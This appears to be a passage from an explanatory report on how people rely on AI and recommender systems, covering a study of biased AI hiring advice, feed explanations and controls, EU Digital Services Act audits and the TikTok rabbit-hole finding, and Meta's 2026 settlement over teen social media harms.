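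Participants first made a decision without AI. They then made three more with recommendations they believed came from an AI system, though the researchers had set the bias. Some biases imitated those of real language models, while others were more extreme or favored the opposite group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favored White applicants | How often participants chose more White applicants |
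|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| No racial preference | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias for White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants had no significant racial preference without AI, but they followed the moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted the extreme ones only slightly. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs, where participants chose more White applicants 85% of the time when extreme recommendations favored White applicants and 14% of the time when they favored the other group.

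The design made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI to choose among them. Recruiters might resist more if the software rejected an obviously better applicant. The participants also had no stake in the result, and most had little or no hiring experience, although Wilson and colleagues found no sign that experience made a difference. But recruiters often have several applicants of similar quality, and using AI to choose among them can do serious harm if it always favors the same group.

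Distrusting the AI protected people only partly. Among people who called the recommendations poor, extreme bias against White applicants for high-status jobs still reduced the chance of choosing more White applicants by about 45 percentage points. People who said the recommendations weren't important mostly resisted extreme bias that matched common racial stereotypes, but followed extreme bias in the opposite direction. They may have noticed only the kind of bias they expected. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants rated the advice after using it.

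One possible remedy was an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people associate racial groups with high or low status. Some participants took it before choosing applicants, and others took it afterwards. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% among those who took the test first.

The evidence is weaker than that statement suggests. Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices overall, but no direct comparison between groups was statistically significant. The main finding concerned the kind of job, not the AI's advice, so it doesn't establish that the test made people follow biased recommendations less. Removing the bias from the recommendations is a more promising remedy, since participants who received neutral advice showed no racial preference.

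### Why users learn little from a feed's mistakes

In the forecasting experiments, participants saw the right answer immediately after each forecast. People who rely on a recommender rarely get such clear feedback.

Users see only what the system selected. Suppose a recruiter interviews the top 30 of 400 applicants and finds 24 of them suitable. The recruiter may conclude that the ranking works well. But if 80% of the other applicants are also suitable, choosing 30 at random would have worked just as well. The recruiter could discover this by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants from lower down the list, but that takes time, and few would do it without a reason to suspect the software.

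Because people rarely notice wrongful exclusions, a company can gain their trust by making its filter stricter. Users then see fewer obvious mistakes, even if wrongful exclusions have increased by much more than the obvious mistakes have decreased.

Feedback can also arrive too late to be useful. A pensioner may discover that an investment was a scam only when they try to withdraw their money, months after seeing the advert. A teenager who feels worse about their body after a school term can't tell which videos contributed, or whether the cause was something else. Meanwhile, both have used the system hundreds of times without an obvious failure.

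Many harms from recommendation errors fall only on people other than the user. A recruiter doesn't suffer when a good applicant loses an interview to another good applicant. Someone who enjoys a false rumor about a neighbor may consider it a good recommendation. Even users who learn perfectly from their own experience would have no reason to stop relying on a system whose errors mainly hurt others.

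*Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that people's preferences between human and algorithmic decisions depended on relative accuracy, but even more on relative costs and benefits, and that people tended to keep the default option. A ranked feed is free, convenient and often the first thing an app displays, so users can notice its mistakes and trust it less but still keep using it.

### Explanations, controls and disclosing errors

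Companies and regulators often propose explaining recommendations to users. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers need to measure separately how people respond to good and bad recommendations. A persuasive explanation makes every recommendation more attractive, while an informative one helps people distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. Even when most recommendations are good, a persuasive explanation can do more harm than good if following a bad recommendation is much worse than missing a good one.

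| | Good recommendations followed | Bad recommendations followed | Total followed | Total error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 70 | 94 |
| Persuasive explanation | 68 | 17 | 85 | 97 |
| Informative explanation | 64 | 8 | 72 | 56 |

A company that counted only how many recommendations people followed would choose the persuasive explanation, even though it has a higher error cost than no explanation. A survey of users' confidence could be just as misleading.

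The evidence on real explanations is mixed. Research cited by Wilson and colleagues found that explanations can reduce reliance on wrong advice, but the effect depends on the type of explanation and is larger when the task is difficult. For social media, Chan and colleagues cite early work on Facebook's News Feed that found limited benefits, partly because the explanations were too generic. A label such as "this post is popular" doesn't help someone judge whether the post is true or worth their time. Explanations may also fail to reduce people's preference for the top item if that preference comes from reading order.

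Many people don't know enough about feeds to look for an explanation or use a control. In one study that Chan and colleagues cite, more than half of 40 participants didn't know that an algorithm selected the posts in their Facebook feed. In another, 44% of surveyed YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence recommendations.

Giving people some control over an algorithm can make them rely on it more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This helps if the algorithm forecasts better than they do, but a small amount of control might also make people comfortable with a system that serves them badly. Some controls give users little power. The buttons on YouTube, for example, had little effect on unwanted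 recommendations.

Disclosing a system's errors can make people's reliance on it worse as well as better. The practice rounds in the 2015 experiments were a form of disclosure, and they led people to abandon a model that was more accurate than they were. Showing people their own errors for comparison didn't solve the problem. In hiring, by contrast, Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment with German and Turkish applicants in which people relied less on biased recommendations when they noticed the bias. The two results suggest that the effect depends on what is disclosed, because an average error rate gives people a reason to doubt every recommendation, while a warning about a specific bias tells them which ones to check.

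*In Praise of Computation* found that a significant number of people became more willing to choose an algorithm after learning general information about it, though many others did not. This change in preference doesn't show that people relied on the algorithm more wisely, which would require evidence that they followed it when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

### What stated trust reveals about use

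People report some reluctance towards AI even as they use it heavily. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. On average, consumers responded 0.21 standard deviations less favorably to AI than to the alternative. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to the alternative would be more favorable than a random response to AI about 56% of the time. The difference was small and varied with the kind of product or service and with what the researchers called the AI.

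Zehnle and colleagues contrast this resistance with the billions of people who use AI every day through tools such as ChatGPT. They argue that resistance changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Someone who reads about an unfamiliar "algorithm" in an experiment may react differently from someone who asks a familiar assistant which laptop to buy. An average over 20 years may also be a poor measure of attitudes to the assistants people use now.

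People's trust in assistants that also act for them, such as by choosing and ordering a product, may depend on more than the quality of the advice. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) analysed 287 results covering more than 119,000 people and found that acceptance of AI depends on its capability, its role, the breadth of its expertise and how human it seems. A human-like manner can therefore make people more willing to accept an assistant without improving its recommendations.

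In Chan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, participants aged 35 and over rated popular posts as slightly more exaggerated or misleading than participants aged 25 to 34 did. Age had no significant effect on post selection, but everyone had to select at least one post from each screen, so the experiment couldn't show whether the more sceptical participants would have used the feed less.

Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that people trust a recommender, and people who distrust one may well keep using it. Similarly, the time people spent on Twitter's ranked timeline did not match how much they wanted to see its political tweets.

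In hiring, the person who distrusts the system may not be the one who decides whether to use it. MIT describes research which found that people tend to want a human recruiter who can consider their individual circumstances. Even with a human recruiter, an applicant may lose the job because of biased software if the recruiter follows its recommendations.

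## Official investigations, required audits and court cases

Users can judge a recommender only by the items it shows them, and outside researchers depend on volunteers, scripted accounts or a company's goodwill. Regulators and courts can demand internal documents, raw data and testimony, and they can order a company to change its system. The European Union requires large platforms to look for harm every year, while in the United States most of the pressure on platforms comes from lawsuits.

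### How the Digital Services Act works

The strictest duties in the DSA apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such a platform must:

1. Assess, at least once a year, the risks it creates for minors, public health, elections, fundamental rights and people's physical and mental wellbeing, including any part that its recommender plays.
2. Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.
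3. Pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year.
4. Give data to regulators and to approved researchers who study these risks.

The platform must also publish its risk assessment and audit report, though it may remove confidential information first. The European Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

These duties let several people check the same claim. Suppose a video platform reports that its feed rarely shows teenagers long runs of diet videos. An auditor can ask for the logs behind that claim, and a university team can request similar logs and count the runs independently.

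Since October 2025, researchers have been able to request internal data through a national regulator. Viewing records for a random sample of teenage accounts would show how many teenagers have feeds like the worst ones in the simulated-account audits. Neither donated files nor small surveys have established this. Researchers would still need surveys or health records to learn how the teenagers felt, and they would need the company to cooperate. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to simpler data that is already public on the platform, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

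### What paid auditors can test

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors give a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative for each duty. They can read documents, interview engineers and experiment with the recommender.

Two duties are easy to check. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations, and a very large platform must also offer at least one feed that doesn't use a profile of the user. An auditor can read the explanation, switch feeds and see whether the recommendations still depend on the account's history. A positive conclusion means only that the explanation and the option exist. The default feed may still be unsafe, and few people may use the alternative.

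It is much harder to audit whether a platform has reduced a risk effectively than to audit a company's accounts. Platforms pay the auditors who carry out their Digital Services Act (DSA) audits, just as companies pay the accountants who audit their books, but accountants test the figures against detailed standards. Critics of the DSA audits argue that auditors of recommenders have no comparable standards.

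Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 sessions in which a teenager watched three diet videos, and finds that in 140 of them at least five of the next 20 videos were also about dieting. The auditor can measure this 14% accurately but can't say whether it is acceptable, because the law sets no limit. The auditor must therefore accept the company's benchmark or invent another, and a firm that hopes to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. The DSA reduces this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result and by stopping a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

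In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) points out the same gap in TikTok's risk assessment for 2025. TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly viewing similar videos can harm wellbeing even when every video follows its rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also covers extended use and dangerous challenges. It rated that category's risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

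The main safeguard is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It supported the lower rating by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so those figures don't show that it works. Isola adds that TikTok measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by whether those people's feeds changed.

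### The Commission's case against TikTok

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of rabbit holes or done enough to reduce it. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. If someone lingers on a weight-loss video, the system treats this as interest and recommends another, and watching that one strengthens the signal. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) lists the possible effects as sadness, anxiety, lower self-esteem, body dissatisfaction, and the worsening of existing eating disorders and other conditions.

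According to officials cited in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), the investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One official called them the "least harmful" category. Examples included "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend. The officials argued that such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage when a user sees hundreds or thousands of them.

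The case is unusual because a filter that checks each video separately could work perfectly and still allow the harm. To answer the charge, TikTok would have to limit repetition rather than remove more videos.

The Commission found that TikTok's existing remedies do too little. Dispersion doesn't sufficiently reduce the number of similar videos, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The last finding is consistent with Mozilla's results for YouTube's buttons.

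According to Martin, the investigators obtained internal documents and data, and specialists in mental health and system design helped them study about 20,000 videos. An official said the investigators had enough information without the exact algorithm. They are keeping their methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for the tests. The concern is reasonable, since Meta deleted scam adverts that Japanese regulators were likely to find in its advert library.

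But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work. The median user watches 90 videos a day, so 20,000 videos are roughly seven months of one person's viewing. How well they represent TikTok's users depends on how many accounts they came from and how those accounts behaved. The effect may also vary by subject, as it did in the audit by Pecher's team, where TikTok recommended far more videos on US politics than on vaccines.

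TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives people direct control over what they see, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision.

### Would less reliance on viewing time help?

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time to make recommendations. It also wants controls that are easier to find and regular tests of the algorithm.

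An explicit request not to see something is better evidence of what a person wants than the time they spend looking at it, because a person may stare at something distressing without wanting more of it. Some evidence supports this. Kuaishou users watched videos they later reported for about as long as other videos, and Twitter users did not especially want the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking chose for them.

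But nearly every user supplies viewing time. Many people rarely press a button, so without viewing time the system would have little information about them and might fall back on popular videos, which serve people with unusual tastes badly. Some vulnerable users also ask for the content that harms them. A teenager with an eating disorder may press "like" on every weight-loss video, and a feed that follows explicit preferences would keep supplying them. Limiting repetition would help that teenager more than measuring interest differently.

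The case follows two other preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February, the European Commission objected to TikTok's addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, it raised concerns about the safety of minors' accounts. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds can make their accounts public, which lets TikTok recommend their videos to any other user (IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

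In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published a position paper on recommender systems in May 2026. A regulator can use such a paper to set out its view of a whole industry without first proving a breach by any company, so the paper involves no formal charges or fines.

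### The Los Angeles verdict

A Los Angeles jury returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had harmed her. The case has been under appeal since July 2026.

The sum is trivial for either company, but individuals and school districts have filed thousands of similar lawsuits. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that Meta's later agreement with the states does not directly affect these lawsuits. About 2,000 awards of $6 million each would cost as much as the guaranteed part of that agreement.

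### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' trial against Meta began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. They alleged that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use by young people, had misled the public about the risks and had illegally collected data from children under 13. Eight days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

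The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) values Meta's multistate settlement at up to $17.1 billion. New Jersey's attorney general put the guaranteed minimum at $12.1 billion, according to PPC Land. Most of the difference depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Many headlines reported $18 billion, which is about the total that AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives for this settlement and a separate Texas agreement combined. If Meta pays the minimum evenly over ten years, each year's payment will equal about 0.7% of its 2024 revenue.

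The main terms for users aged 13 to 17 are:

| Area | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| Time | Limit use to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and block access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent changes the settings |
| Recommendations | Offer a feed without personalised recommendations, and a way to turn off autoplay |
| Comparison with others | Hide the number of likes by default and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |
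| Reports | Respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours |
| Monitoring | Give an independent auditor access to staff, systems and raw data |

The term on reports requires Meta to handle them quickly but doesn't require it to handle them accurately. Meta could comply even if it wrongly rejected 90% of reports within minutes. This risk is real, since Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company mishandled 96% of valid reports about fraudsters.

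### The feed without recommendations

Instagram announced that it would introduce the new feed in December 2026. Teenagers who choose it see only posts from accounts they follow, newest first, and can apply it to the home feed, Reels or both. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that parents who supervise an account can make it the default.

The option could prevent a rabbit hole that depends on videos from strangers. It won't help teenagers who never choose it, and those who most enjoy the recommendations may be the least likely to switch. A teenager who already follows weight-loss accounts will still see their posts. The experiment on X suggested that people who follow accounts because of the algorithm keep seeing them in their chronological feeds. Switching can also increase one harm while reducing another, since the chronological feed in the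 2020 Facebook experiment contained more untrustworthy content.

The settlement changes less for teenagers who stay with the default. Meta must maintain and review its existing limits on inappropriate content, but under the agreement, Meta's own policies determine what counts as inappropriate. In Meta's study of teenagers and body image, tools designed to catch rule violations missed almost all the sensitive posts. If Meta's teen policies don't cover such posts, Meta could comply fully and still recommend them. The Commission's case against TikTok concerns this kind of material.

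### Age checks and two kinds of error

All these protections depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Within a year, it must check the age of every user in the participating states. The settlement limits how often the checks may mistake a teenager for an adult. For methods that Meta buys from others, the limit is 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds. For methods it develops itself, the limits are 7% and 14% in the first year, then 5% and 10%.

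EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, points out that the targets set no limit on mistaking adults for teenagers. A system that treated everyone as a teenager would meet every target. A company that faces penalties for only one kind of error has a reason to accept many more of the other. Suppose a platform has 10 million teenage and 90 million adult users, and a stricter age check catches another 2% of the teenagers but wrongly restricts another 5% of the adults. The stricter check protects 200,000 more teenagers and restricts 4.5 million more adults. Those adults can appeal, but they may have to provide more evidence of their age.

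EFF also objects that the settlement makes Meta collect, analyse and keep more information about teenagers. If a teenager accepts parental supervision, the parent sees the usernames of the teenager's contacts and of anyone who messages the teenager, and gets a notice when the teenager repeatedly searches for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Such a notice could save a life, but it could also discourage a teenager who fears their parents from looking for help.

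### Who sees the auditor's findings

The auditor reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta must prepare a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Most obligations last ten years. The public will get summaries of the findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and only the participating governments and courts can enforce the terms.

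Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the independent check but told Bansal and Hendrix that the public was unlikely to see the underlying data, because the states would have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta's auditor has an easier task than a DSA auditor in one respect, because many of the terms are specific. Anyone with the logs can verify that Instagram blocks teenagers at midnight, though this would not show whether teenagers sleep better.

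Scientific American reports that the settlement will also fund a foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online. How much its researchers learn will depend on whether they get access to the viewing records.

### Milestone or Trojan horse?

Supporters value the speed and legal force of the changes. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, stresses that the changes will come within months. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance told Bansal and Hendrix that turning off algorithmic feeds and hiding likes would help combat compulsive use and social comparison. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argued that Meta had conceded that law enforcers can regulate a platform's design by asking a court to approve the terms.

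The most common criticism is that the settlement does not change the recommender itself. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law said the settlement does not disrupt personalisation, the main driver of Meta's business. The Center for Digital Democracy welcomed the changes but wants outsiders to examine how the systems work, rather than only confirm that Meta has switched a feature on. New Mexico, which did not join the settlement, had won its own case against Meta at trial. Its attorney general says the settlement leaves out child protections the state won in that case, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

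Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, went further in the same discussion and called the settlement a "Trojan horse". In an early reading, he found no real disclosure of harm and no duty of care, and he worried that the rules would make it harder for platforms with a different business model to enter the market. Meta (2026) has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that they will be truly effective only if its competitors join. Both could be right. Common rules would protect teenagers better, because those blocked from Instagram at midnight can open TikTok, but a large company can also afford age checks that a small one can't.

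Others think the settlement goes too far. An article in Lawfare argues that the US Constitution protects a company's choices about its feed, and that states should not use a settlement to obtain what courts have stopped them from imposing by law. A federal appeals court had preliminarily blocked a similar California rule on like counts. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, considers dissatisfaction on all sides normal, since each party to a settlement gives something up.

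### What a verdict proves about causation

In a US civil case, the jury decides only what is more likely than not. Under California law, negligence must also have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the only one. The Los Angeles verdict is therefore a finding that the companies' conduct contributed to one person's injuries. It does not establish how many other people they injured. It also does not separate the recommender's effect from that of other features, such as infinite scroll, because the case concerned the products' design more broadly.

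An effect on many people can be hard to prove for any one of them. Suppose that 4% of teenagers would develop a certain problem with a safer feed, and 6% develop it with the actual one. If the feed never prevents the problem in anyone, then

probability that the feed made the difference for an affected teenager = (6% − 4%)/6% = 1/3

Among a million teenagers, the feed would cause 20,000 of the 60,000 cases. Each affected teenager would still probably have had the problem without the feed. On these statistics alone, the probability that the feed caused a particular teenager's problem exceeds 50% only if the feed more than doubles the risk.

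Juries also hear evidence about the individual, such as viewing history and when the symptoms began. This evidence can justify a verdict even if the average effect is small, but it can also mislead, because someone who is already becoming ill may start watching different videos. The appeal is unlikely to resolve whether the viewing caused the symptoms, because appeal courts mostly review how the trial court applied the law and whether the evidence could support the verdict, and don't weigh the evidence again.

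### What settlements and preliminary findings prove

The settlement does not establish causation. Meta may have settled because it feared losing or because it decided that certainty was worth the price. The trial stopped after about a week, so no jury ruled on the states' evidence.

Even a win for the states might have established little about mental health, because their claims included deception, which concerns what Meta told the public. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposed the lawsuit, Meta objected that the states never tried to show that any individual teenager saw the company's statements, believed them or was harmed by them. The objection comes from one side, but proving that a company misled people is different from proving that its product made them ill.

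A preliminary finding under the DSA is an accusation that a regulator makes after investigating but before hearing the company's full defence. If the Commission confirms its finding against TikTok, the decision will establish that the company failed to assess and reduce a risk. The Commission does not have to show that the feed injured anyone in particular. This lower requirement is justified because severe harms are too rare for most experiments to detect, and proof of injury might take years. But a fine would not be evidence that TikTok's feed had caused a given number of eating disorders.

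### Evidence that courts and regulators could demand

Companies hold better evidence. Chase Nasca, an American, died by suicide at 16 in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. An internal TikTok review, which Bloomberg obtained and Martin describes, found that he had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

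Nobody can tell from one death whether the changes would have prevented it. But if TikTok assigned the control group at random, the two groups form a larger experiment than any outside researcher could run. Comparing them would show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure. With health records for enough users, the comparison might also show whether the changes reduced self-harm.

Instagram's new feed could also produce such evidence if Meta showed a prompt about it to a random half of teenagers. Simply comparing teenagers who choose the feed with those who don't would not be enough, because the two groups will differ in other ways. Suppose that 15% of the prompted half switch and 5% of the others do, and that the share who report feeling worse about their bodies is half a percentage point lower in the prompted half. If the prompt affects that share only through the feed, switching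 lowered it by 5 percentage points (0.5/0.10) among the teenagers who switched because of the prompt. Meta's auditor could recommend a test like this, although Meta would be free to refuse.
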